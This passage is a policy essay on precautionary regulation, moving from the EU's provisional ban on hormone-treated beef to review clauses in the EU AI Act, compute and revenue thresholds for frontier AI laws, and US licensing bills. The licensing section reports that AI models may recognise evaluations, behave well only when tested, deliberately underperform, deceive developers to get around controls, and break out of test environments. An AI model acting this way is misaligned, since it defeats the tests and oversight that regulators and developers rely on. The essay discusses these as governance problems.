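The ban covered six hormones, and at first the EU did not describe it as provisional. A WTO panel ruled against the EU in August 1997, and the Appellate Body did so in January 1998 for lack of a risk assessment. The EU kept the ban, and in July 1999 the United States and Canada responded with trade sanctions of 116.8 million US dollars and 11.3 million Canadian dollars respectively, according to the European Commission's *WT/DS48*.

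Meanwhile, to produce the missing assessment, the Commission funded studies on all six hormones, requested data from the countries that allowed them, and published an open call to industry. According to the recitals of the resulting law, in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2000)320*, the Commission's scientific committee concluded in 1999 that a substantial body of evidence suggested oestradiol 17β both starts and promotes tumours. The committee could not estimate the risk from the other five hormones in numbers. It reviewed newer findings in 2000 and 2002 and did not change its conclusions, although another EU committee had noted that oestradiol causes cancer only after prolonged exposure to high levels.

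In September 2003 the EU therefore split the ban, prohibiting oestradiol permanently as a growth promoter and the other five hormones provisionally while it looked for more complete information. *Draft statement of the Council's reasons* (Times Higher Education, 2003) describes the provisional ban as a "temporary precautionary prohibition".

That prohibition is now 23 years old. The European Union's *Council Directive 96/22/EC* (1996), in its consolidated version of December 2008, still lists the five hormones as "provisionally prohibited substances". The Commission must seek additional information about them and keep the ban under "regular review", but the directive contains no review date and no description of the evidence that would end it.

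WTO law hasn't settled the matter either. In October 2008 the Appellate Body reversed a panel's finding against the 2003 law, but didn't decide whether the provisional ban was lawful. It also reversed the panel's finding that the continued American and Canadian sanctions broke WTO rules, according to The Cattle Site's *WTO Dispute on Hormone-treated Meat*. Both sides claimed vindication. In 2009 the EU agreed to admit more beef from cattle raised without hormones, and the United States agreed to suspend its tariffs. The deal reduced the pressure on both governments but didn't resolve the scientific question.

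Protectionism only partly explains why the EU's ban on hormone-treated beef has lasted so long. Many European cattle producers support the ban because they fear cheaper imports, but they can't use the hormones either, and the Commission did far more research than Japan had done. Americans have eaten this beef since the 1950s, so a lack of exposed people can't explain why the evidence remains insufficient. Nobody has defined "sufficient", so each new study can leave the dispute unresolved.

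The same 2003 law left farmers a few veterinary uses of oestradiol, some for a transitional period and others subject to review by a deadline. By the end of 2008 the EU had removed the remaining uses in food-producing animals. The review deadline probably helped, though it is also easier to complete a ban that most governments support than to lift one.

### Would a deadline be better?

A fixed expiry date would have forced European politicians to vote on the five hormones again. But a deadline can also arrive before the evidence does. Suppose a regulator suspends a food additive until trials make it unlikely that more than 1 person in 1,000 has a serious reaction. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that none of *n* volunteers reacts is

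(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a serious reaction occurs in 1 in 1,000 people, the chance of seeing none among *n* volunteers falls to 5 per cent when *n* is about 3,000. Laboratories that can test 500 volunteers a year therefore need six years without a serious reaction to rule out that rate. A suspension that expired after three years would end with 1,500 volunteers tested, enough to rule out only rates above about 1 in 500. If the reaction takes ten years to appear, the regulator has to wait ten years longer.

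A total ban that also covers trials creates the opposite problem, since *n* stays at zero and the condition for lifting the ban can never be met. Von Schomberg's warning that bans can stop people from learning applies here. The Commission's exception for tests is one remedy. Evidence from countries that allow the product is another, though the hormone dispute shows that a government may not accept such evidence.

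There are three common ways to design the end of a measure, and they differ most in what happens if everybody does nothing:

| Design | If nobody acts | Problem it solves | Problem it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed expiry | The measure ends | A measure that continues through neglect | It may end before the evidence exists |
| Scheduled review | The measure continues | Findings that nobody examines | The reviewer can always ask for more research |
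| Release on stated evidence | The measure continues until someone supplies the evidence | Uncertainty about what would be enough | The standard may be impossible to meet, or nobody may pay for the studies |

Fixed expiry suits measures whose lapse would do limited or reversible damage. It is poorly suited to measures against dangers such as antibiotic resistance, because a few months without protection might undo years of it. Expiry forces legislators to decide whether to renew a measure, but they can renew it routinely without looking at the science.

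Stating in advance what evidence would end a provisional measure would have helped most in the hormones case. If the EU had specified in 2003 which studies, at which doses, would persuade it to allow progesterone, exporters could have decided whether to pay for them, and a WTO panel could have judged whether the demand was reasonable. A regulator who wants to keep a ban can demand impossible evidence, such as proof of no risk at any dose, but such a demand is easier to challenge in writing than a promise of regular review. Regulators must also be able to revise the standard, because later research may reveal a danger that the original studies were not designed to detect.

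Combining the last two designs seems best for most serious threats. The regulator states what evidence it needs and sets a date by which it must report whether anyone is producing that evidence. The measure can continue if the research was under way but slow, but it should become harder to keep if the research was feasible and the government neglected it, roughly as happened to Japan.

### Review clauses in the EU AI Act

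The EU AI Act relies on scheduled review. Its rules don't expire, and none of them lapses if the expected harm fails to appear. The main dates are in the European Commission's *Article 112*:

- Every year, the Commission assesses whether to amend the list of banned AI practices and the list of high-risk uses.
- By 2 August 2028, it evaluates whether the AI Office has sufficient powers. By the same date, and then every four years, it reports on whether to add new areas of high-risk use and on the transparency and supervision rules.
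- By 2 August 2029, and then every four years, it reports on the Act as a whole.
- By 2 August 2031, it assesses how well enforcement has worked.

The AI Office must also develop a method for evaluating risk levels to guide these reviews. That method could supply the standard the hormone directive lacks, but Article 112 doesn't specify what evidence would justify removing a practice from either list.

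The yearly assessments continue for as long as the Commission holds its delegated powers, which let it change parts of the Act, including the compute threshold for general-purpose models, without a new law. These powers run for five years from 1 August 2024, then renew automatically for another five unless the European Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the first period ends. Because renewal is the default, the powers can continue without anyone deciding to extend them.

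Lawmakers didn't wait for the 2028 reports before changing the Act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved two starting dates and added two bans:

| Rule | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
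| Bans on AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The new bans suggest that the Act can be updated quickly to address a new harm. Lawmakers cited the duty to keep the list of banned practices under review and the widespread use of "nudification" apps. But the harm was already evident by then, and it is not yet clear whether the Act's reviews can deal with a danger that is still uncertain or remove a rule that has proved unnecessary.

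Lawmakers attributed the postponements to delays in the technical standards that companies need to comply and in setting up the national authorities that would supervise them. New evidence about risk played no part. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 would have linked the start of the duties to the availability of standards, according to Foxxe Labs' *Digital Omnibus Could Push EU AI Act High-Risk Compliance to December 2027*. The final law has fixed dates instead. These give companies certainty and prevent slow standards bodies from delaying protection further, but if the standards are late again, lawmakers will have to decide in 2027 whether to postpone the duties once more.

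A 16-month delay can also have much longer effects. If a high-risk system is already on the market before the new date, the duties apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which providers and public authorities must make compliant by 2 August 2030. A company that starts selling a high-risk hiring tool to private employers in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same design for years without meeting the duties.

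## May AI rules single out frontier developers?

Two companies that sell the same hiring tool may have different duties because one launched it a month earlier. Laws on the most capable AI models also treat developers differently, depending on how much computation they used in training and, in three American states, on their revenue. These laws meet the non-discrimination condition only if their criteria reflect real differences in risk, or at least in what companies can afford.

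### Where the lines are

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model is in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* (text as of 27 July 2026). The Commission must change the figure when better algorithms or hardware make it outdated.

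The threshold creates only a presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on criteria such as the number of parameters and the size or quality of the training data, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII*. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can then argue that, "exceptionally", its model poses no systemic risk, but the duties apply unless it convinces the Commission. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

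California classifies developers by training compute and revenue. In AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archive copy of the state's law, a "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A "large frontier developer" is one whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, also exceeded 500 million dollars in the previous calendar year. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same two tests. The Illinois text cited here is the engrossed version, which preceded the one the governor signed.

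| Law | Training compute | Annual revenue | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10²⁵ | No test | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ | Above $500 million for the heavier duties | Enacted September 2025 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Above 10²⁶ | Above $500 million for the heavier duties | In force from January 2027 |
| Illinois | Above 10²⁶ | Above $500 million for the heavier duties | In force from January 2027, with yearly independent audits from 2028 |

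The dates for New York come from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the starting date for Illinois comes from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. California has no equivalent of the EU's power to designate or exempt a single model. Its Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature, and must do so every year from January 2027.

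### Why count computation?

Lawmakers chose training compute as a proxy for risk. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, explains why it is useful. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. A developer can estimate the amount before training starts, and outsiders such as cloud providers may be able to check it without seeing trade secrets. Large training runs are also expensive, so a compute threshold applies mainly to companies with a lot of money.

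Early measurement is especially useful for precautionary measures. If regulators had to wait for evidence of harm, or even for tests of the finished model, a company might already have used or published the model before they could act.

An earlier paper from GovAI, also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommends compute as the best available way to find models that deserve "regulatory oversight and further scrutiny". This is a modest claim, because a filter for choosing which models to examine can acceptably make more mistakes than a rule for deciding which are dangerous, provided somebody corrects the mistakes afterwards.

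### Where the proxy fails

Developers keep getting the same capability from less computation. If the amount they need falls by two thirds every year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three, which is below even the EU's threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

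Developers can also replace computation during training with computation at run time, when somebody uses the model. A model may reason at length before it answers, or produce many answers and select the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) estimates that a capability requiring 10²⁶ training FLOP in a model that answers in one pass may require only 10²⁴ with these methods. None of the thresholds counts run-time computation, which would be hard to count in advance because users often decide how much to buy. The same model may therefore be harmless with little run-time computation but dangerous with a lot.

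Distillation, training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, causes a similar problem. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that distillation separates a model's capabilities from the original training run. An earlier New York text covered models distilled from frontier models, but the amended definition does not include them. Without a minimum size, such a clause would also cover many small, harmless models.

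Fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model, typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original computation. Before finalising its guidelines, the EU's AI Office proposed to treat a company that modifies a model as the provider of a systemic-risk model if the modification took more than a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, as Pinsent Masons reported. Somebody could use 10²⁴ FLOP to remove the safeguards from a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP and stay well below that threshold.

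The EU's threshold also covers models that are no longer near the frontier. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed it in the following months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. The figure dates from 2023 and was still in the Act in July 2026. Raising it would exempt some models that pose little risk, but also more of the efficient and dangerous ones, so no single number can both exempt the low-risk models and cover the dangerous ones.

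Erben and his co-authors suggest using compute only to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, not to track a fixed level of capability. This suits precaution in one respect, because new and poorly understood abilities usually appear at the frontier first. But a model that can help someone make a virus doesn't become safer when 20 better models exist. The best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are only months behind the best closed ones. A rule based on rank could therefore stop covering a dangerous ability at about the time it becomes available to everyone.

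### Two models with the same ability

A common rule of thumb for training compute is

*C* ≈ 6*ND*,

where *N* is the number of parameters that work on each token (a word or part of a word) and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. Suppose two models do equally well on tests of whether they could help with a serious cyberattack. Model A uses all its parameters on every token, while B has a more efficient design that uses a small part of them at a time. The figures are invented.

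| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters at work on each token | 300 billion | 40 billion |
| Tokens of training text | 10 trillion | 15 trillion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Above the EU's threshold? | Yes | No |

Under the AI Act, A's developer has to evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain good cybersecurity. B's developer has none of these duties unless B's capabilities bring it into the class by another route. California's rules cover neither model. The example is plausible, since an EU official quoted by Pinsent Masons said the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that "frontier capabilities can also be reached with less compute".

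The Act partly remedies this. B's developer must also notify the Commission if its model has high impact capabilities, since the duty depends on those capabilities and the threshold only creates a presumption that a model has them. But without the presumption, the developer can decide for itself that the model doesn't qualify, so equal treatment depends on the Commission or its scientific panel noticing B and designating it.

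The developer of a regulated model, A, can't escape its duties by pointing to an unregulated model, B, because its only defence is that A poses no systemic risk. That seems right, because if both models could help with a serious attack, it is better to end the inconsistency by regulating B than by exempting A.

### A small company with a dangerous model

The revenue test can fail even when the compute test works. Suppose a start-up has revenue of 50 million dollars but has raised 2 billion from investors. It trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the model turns out to give expert-level help with biological weapons. Under SB 53 the start-up is a frontier developer, but not a large one. It must:

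- publish a basic report with each new model, covering matters such as its languages and intended uses;
- report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours to a suitable authority if people are in imminent danger;
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

A company with $10 billion in revenue and an equally dangerous model must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. This is the risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of damage. The company must publish summaries of its risk assessments and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally. The start-up has none of these duties. Even its duty to report incidents has little force, because in both New York and California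 the civil penalties for failing to report apply only to large developers.

The usual justification for a revenue test is that small companies can't afford the duties. But revenue is a poor measure of what this start-up can afford. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs 2 dollars an hour to rent, training the model costs

2 × 10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) × 2 ≈ 280 million dollars.

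A safety framework that cost 5 million would add less than 2 per cent to the cost of a frontier model. The compute threshold already exempts companies that can't afford to build one, so the revenue test mainly helps well-funded developers that haven't yet earned much.

California's legislators knew about this gap. They wrote that they wanted to avoid burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier", but that these companies' models might later pose catastrophic risks and require new legislation. However, a start-up with a model trained with 10²⁶ operations isn't necessarily behind the frontier. The EU's rules would cover it because they have no revenue test.

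### Does targeting spare the right companies?

Supporters of targeting can defend it as the least burdensome way to find most of the dangerous models. Suppose developers offer 200 general-purpose models, 10 of them dangerous, and a full assessment of one model costs 10 million euros. Assessing every model would cost 2 billion. If a compute threshold selects 15 models, including 8 of the dangerous ones, the cost falls to 150 million. Finding the last two by assessing the other 185 models would cost another 1.85 billion, and companies with harmless models would pay most of it.

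This is a good argument as long as the proxy works. If efficiency gains and distillation mean that the same 15 assessments find only 4 of the 10 dangerous models, the cost is still low but six go undetected. Critics who say that targeting misses risky actors need only show that the developers the rules exempt are no longer much safer than those they cover, not that every small developer is dangerous.

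Another objection is that the largest companies favour regulation because it protects them from competitors. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, September 2026) reported that the head of Anthropic wanted outside evaluators and an antitrust waiver so that companies could coordinate on safety. A waiver would let established companies make agreements that competition law might otherwise forbid, so a regulator would have reason to limit it to safety and to let newcomers take part. But a company that feared its own technology might ask for the same measures, so a company's support for them is weak evidence about its motives.

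The objection is strongest against duties that apply to everyone. A duty that costs 20 million dollars a year takes 0.1 per cent of revenue from a company that earns 20 billion, but 10 per cent from one that earns 200 million. The state laws avoid this by putting the expensive duties only on large developers. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that New York replaced a definition of "large" based on compute with one based on revenue, which narrowed the group of developers covered.

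Targeted rules can still favour established companies, partly because costs rise suddenly at the threshold. If a company crosses the threshold by growing its revenue from 490 to 510 million dollars, a duty that costs 20 million dollars to meet uses up all the extra revenue, so the company may prefer not to grow. Phasing in the duties would reduce this problem.

Large companies can also influence the standards. In California, a developer's framework must explain how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", and legislators noted that major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily. The law therefore requires large companies to do much of what they already do, while newcomers that pass 500 million dollars in annual revenue will have to adapt to practices their rivals helped to create. This is a reason for public authorities to write the standards, but it does not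 justify leaving frontier models unregulated.

### Open-weight developers

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) finds that open-weight models are often good for innovation, competition, privacy and science but may be easier to misuse. It also reports that the EU exempts open models from some transparency duties unless they pose systemic risk. These duties therefore apply to both open and closed models that pose systemic risk.

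Identical duties can affect developers very differently, however, because a company that publishes a model's parameters can't withdraw them and often can't see who is using them. Open-weight developers could argue that they need lighter duties because they can't meet some of the usual ones. But the same lack of control makes a dangerous open model riskier, which supports stricter safeguards before release.

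*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock et al., 2026) argues that regulators should judge a burden relative to the company's size, its capacity and the way it releases the model, and should consider whether the company caused its own constraints. A developer that publishes a dangerous model has chosen to give up control over it. This wouldn't justify extra duties for open models in general, since many have no dangerous abilities. Regulators could also ask the websites that host models to do some of the monitoring. The California report suggests that these websites publish download figures, because developers may be unable to track downloads themselves.

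The revenue test treats open-weight developers rather arbitrarily. A research company that gives its models away may earn very little, while a social media company earns a lot from advertising. If both publish equally capable models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, only the social media company counts as a large frontier developer.

### Foreign developers

New York's law covers models that developers build, deploy or operate at least partly in the state, wherever the company has its headquarters, so it treats local and foreign companies alike. However, its exemption for academic research applies only to accredited colleges and universities "in New York State". A university in Boston whose model runs in New York doesn't qualify, although its research is no more dangerous. Few universities can afford 10²⁶ FLOP, so the difference matters little in practice, but it is hard to justify objectively.

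The EU's threshold applies to foreign and European developers alike, but most leading developers are American or Chinese. This unequal effect isn't enough to show discrimination, because the companies that build the largest models may come from those countries. The reasons for choosing or changing the threshold matter more. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local firms. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported revising the threshold and letting developers rebut the classification.

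A higher threshold could therefore be either a favour to European companies or a reasonable response to technical progress. The AI Act allows the Commission to change the threshold only to reflect the state of the art. If the Commission set a new threshold just above the largest European model, it would need evidence that models below the threshold were less capable.

Compute thresholds can also favour foreign companies by accident. A company with few advanced chips has a strong reason to train efficiently, and may reach the frontier without crossing the threshold. New York can also do little to collect a penalty from a foreign developer that publishes a model's parameters and has no office or assets in the state, while a local competitor has to comply. Duties on the cloud companies and websites that make the model available locally would narrow this gap, though people could still download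 copies from elsewhere.

### Compute, capability or company size?

The think tank CERRE (2025) argues that the EU's thresholds depart from technological neutrality, the idea that rules should depend on what a technology does and not on how it works. Measuring capability directly would answer this criticism. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* includes a proposal to combine scores on several standard tests, such as science questions and programming tasks. A statistical method would set each test's weight, and the regulator would compare a model's total score with a reference model's.

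This would probably put models A and B in the same class. But general ability isn't the same as dangerous ability, and leading models now do so well on many older tests that the tests no longer distinguish between them. A developer that wanted to avoid regulation might also train its model to do badly on the tests. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* proposes a different criterion, how widely people use a model. That makes sense for biased advice, which does more damage as more people receive it, but a single user may be enough for a biological attack.

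| Criterion | When it is available | Dangerous models it misses | Models it covers needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training, as an estimate | Efficient, distilled or heavily run models | Large models without dangerous abilities |
| Capability | After at least some training | Models with abilities that the tests don't reveal | Capable models that pose little risk in use |
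| Company size | Before training | Models from small or new companies | Harmless models from large companies |

These weaknesses differ enough for the criteria to work better together. In the earlier example, the regulator could fully assess the 15 models above the compute threshold and give the other 185 a cheap screening test, at 50,000 euros each. If screening flagged the two remaining dangerous models and ten harmless ones, the total cost would be

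150 + 9.25 + 120 ≈ 279 million euros,

about a seventh of the cost of assessing everything. Mougan and his co-authors recommend a similar progression from cheap tests to demanding ones. The saving depends on a screening test that rarely passes a dangerous model, which is easier to design for known dangers than for new ones.

Company size is most useful for deciding how to share the cost of assessing models. A regulator could pay for part of a small company's assessment or give the company more time for paperwork, but still require the assessment before release if the model might be dangerous.

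## Would licensing frontier AI models be proportionate?

The EU and the three American states require some developers to assess their models, but not to wait for permission before releasing them. Under a licensing rule, nobody could release a model, or in a stricter version train one, until a regulator had approved it. This is milder than a ban, such as the one in the proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, because the developer can end the restriction by meeting the regulator's conditions. But if the regulator does nothing, the model stays off the market, whereas normally it would go on sale.

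### The proposals in Washington

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals on frontier AI that members of the US Congress had put forward by early December 2026. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place.

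Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It is the only one of the three that Hashim and colleagues describe as a full licensing regime, with approval required before release. Independent verification organisations, outside bodies that evaluate AI companies, would do the testing. Schiff had already praised the idea of "truly independent monitors" inside the companies in September (Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

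The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, sponsored by two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. This is close to licensing, even if companies never apply for a licence, because they couldn't release a model that failed. The Secretary's emergency powers would start almost at once, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider the draft's biggest problem. The sponsors also want civil penalties for violations (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

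The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Representative Lori Trahan published a summary of a revised version on 19 November (Targeted News Service), but the July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), shows how the approach works. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the duties grow with the developer's size, measured over the previous three years:

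- Every frontier developer publishes a report on each new model and reports critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending also publishes a safety framework, hires a yearly auditor and files a disclosure statement.
- A developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending also has an independent verification organisation assess it at least every six months.

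A developer in the middle group needs a current disclosure statement to develop or operate a frontier model. The statement covers matters such as the company's owners and addresses, and nobody has to judge the model before accepting the statement, so the requirement only resembles a licence.

Senators have already proposed prior approval. A 2025 Senate bill would have kept advanced AI systems off the market until they met safety criteria in a Department of Energy programme (Nextgov (2025), *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*). In September 2026 another group of senators was negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court, but would also override state AI laws (Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

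American developers already face a federal review. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking them to submit frontier models voluntarily for 30 days, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Agencies were to develop a classified process for benchmarking the models. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) called the order "formally voluntary" but said it went further than any earlier federal intervention in the industry. Hess (2026) reported in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that a month later it was still unclear which models the order covered and whether companies could really decline. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the administration now does. If so, the realistic alternative to a licensing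 law is an informal review, and a statute with published criteria and a right of appeal could burden developers less.

That June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a qualified third party be required to test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block or deter a release that posed an unacceptable risk, but only on those four grounds and with safeguards against political favouritism. In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous model.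 *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it would revise the draft.

The EU's three-step test asks whether a measure is suitable, necessary and balanced, which is a good way to separate the disagreements about licensing. American judges wouldn't apply that test to any of these laws. Under the July FRONTIER text, for example, a court could overturn a final emergency order if it was "arbitrary, capricious" or otherwise unlawful.

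### Would the tests find the danger?

A licence reduces risk only if regulators refuse dangerous models more often than safe ones. Suppose developers submit 100 models, 10 of them dangerous, and the tests catch 80 per cent of the dangerous models but flag 10 per cent of the safe ones. The regulator refuses 8 dangerous models and 9 safe ones, and approves 2 dangerous ones. If the tests catch only 30 per cent of the dangerous models, the regulator still refuses 9 safe models but approves 7 dangerous ones, and customers may trust those more because they have official approval.

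AI models, unlike cars in crash tests, may detect that they are being tested, which weakens the tests. In 2025 both OpenAI and Anthropic reported that some of their models had written in their reasoning that a situation was probably an evaluation. A model that behaves well only when it detects a likely test would pass and then behave differently in use.

A model's ability to recognize that it is being tested matters most for loss of control, because there the evaluator wants to know what the model does on its own initiative. For biological weapons and cyberattacks, the evaluator wants to know what a determined user could get out of the model, and can push it as hard as such a user would. Recognizing the test is a problem there only if the model deliberately performs badly. So an approval based on tests is better evidence about misuse than about loss of control, although Amodei's proposal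 covers both.

Evidence from ordinary use can fill part of this gap. Under the July FRONTIER text, a developer must report when a model deceives the developer to get around its controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The duty excludes deception in an evaluation designed to provoke it. Government evaluators inside a company, as in the SAFE AI draft, could also look at how a model behaves in the company's own work.

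A licence required only for release would not prevent harm that occurs before release. Jacobs, arguing for her bill, said that companies' models had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies' systems, which can happen before a model is sold. AI that speeds up AI research would also be used mostly inside the company that developed it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) quotes a policy framework that already describes "early signs" of this.

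Approval before training would come early enough, but the regulator would have no model to test. It could check the company's security, its plans for stopping a training run and the record of its previous models. Those are sensible conditions for protecting a model from theft, but the regulator would learn little from them about what the new model will be able to do.

None of these weaknesses is likely to lead an EU court to find licensing unsuitable, because the court requires only a credible account of how a measure helps. But they do suggest that people should be less reassured by a licence for an AI model than by one for an aircraft.

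### What milder measures leave undone

California, New York and Illinois have already enacted the mildest alternatives, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists as transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In rough order of how much they restrict a developer, the alternatives to licensing are:

| Measure | How it helps | Harm it can't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Outsiders can read a company's safety plan and test results, and object | Harm from a company that admits a danger and releases the model anyway |
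| Incident reporting | The government learns from failures and near misses | The first serious incident, if no near miss came before it |
| Outside audit | Somebody independent checks whether the company followed its plan | Harm from a weak plan that the company followed faithfully |
| Liability | A company that would have to pay has a reason to be careful | Harm too large for the company to pay for, or that nobody can trace to a model |
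| Power to block after release | The government can stop further use | Harm before the order, and harm from copies that other people hold |

Liability gives companies too little financial incentive to prevent damage they couldn't pay for. Suppose a company worth 50 billion dollars has a model with a 1 per cent chance of causing a trillion dollars of damage. The expected damage is 10 billion dollars, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most 500 million. It has no financial reason to spend more than that on preventing the disaster. The SAFE AI draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This is useful for damage a company can afford, but much less useful for a catastrophe.

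The gap in auditing can be narrowed. The July FRONTIER text provides for a yearly audit of whether a company follows its safety framework and, for the largest developers, a separate assessment of whether the framework is good enough. The assessor can recommend corrections, and the government gets the report at the same time as the company.

Opponents of licensing would do best to defend a package of these measures that ends with a power to block models. The FRONTIER Act would make that power quite broad. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", and could issue a provisional order before completing the finding. A provisional order lapses after at most 45 days and a final one after at most 90, unless the Secretary makes a new finding. Each order must also state the criteria for lifting it,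 which the EU's hormone directive lacks.

With such a power, the government can act before a release, but only if it knows that a dangerous model exists. A developer may publish its report on a new model on the day of release, and independent assessments may be six months apart, so a company could finish and release a model between two assessments. The obvious fix is to require developers to send the regulator their test results 30 days before release and let it block the model during that time. If the regulator doesn't respond, the company can release the model.

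A notice rule with a power to block would stop any model that a competent regulator could recognise as dangerous within a month. Licensing would also keep a model off the market when the regulator has doubts it can't support. EU judges would therefore probably call licensing necessary, because nobody can show that the milder notice rule is equally effective. The ban on Pfizer's antibiotic survived for the same reason. A legislator isn't bound by that reasoning and may accept a little more risk in return for a much lighter rule.

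The case that no measure milder than licensing would be enough is much stronger when a company publishes a model's parameters than when it sells access, because no order can recall published parameters. A FRONTIER order covers modified versions of a model and binds the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts together with them, but an unconnected person abroad who has already downloaded the parameters can ignore it.

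### What would a licence cost?

Little direct evidence exists on how long AI licensing would take, but two existing reviews suggest the range. The federal review of AI models lasts 30 days. Amodei, who wants AI rules modelled on aviation and worries that drug regulators are too slow, says drug candidates typically take seven or eight years to get through the American and European systems.

Suppose a new model would be worth $12 billion a year more to its users than the one it replaces. A 30-day wait would then cost them about $1 billion. The delay doesn't grow from one model to the next, because if every model waits 30 days, users are always 30 days behind. The company can also run some of its own tests during the review. But if the review took seven years, nobody would want the model by the time it was released.

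Even a short review can cause a long delay if there are too few reviewers. If developers submit three models a month and the reviewers finish two, 12 models are waiting after a year, and the last in the queue will wait six months. The FRONTIER Act seems designed with a shortage in mind. The largest developers it covers don't have to hire an assessor until a year after the government has licensed one with room for new clients. A shortage of assessors therefore delays the duty to hire one, but under a licensing rule it would delay the model itself and become a ban that nobody had voted for. A licensing law could avoid this by setting a deadline after which the regulator must give reasons for withholding approval.

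If licensing costs about $1 billion per model in total and is meant to prevent a disaster that would cost $1 trillion, it must reduce the probability of that disaster by at least 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile. Someone who puts the risk from a new frontier model at 1 per cent needs licensing to remove a tenth of it, which seems achievable for misuse if the tests are reasonably good. Someone who puts the risk at 0.05 per cent would reject licensing even if it eliminated the risk. A six-month queue raises the required reduction to about 0.6 percentage points, so the number of reviewers can matter as much as the size of the risk.

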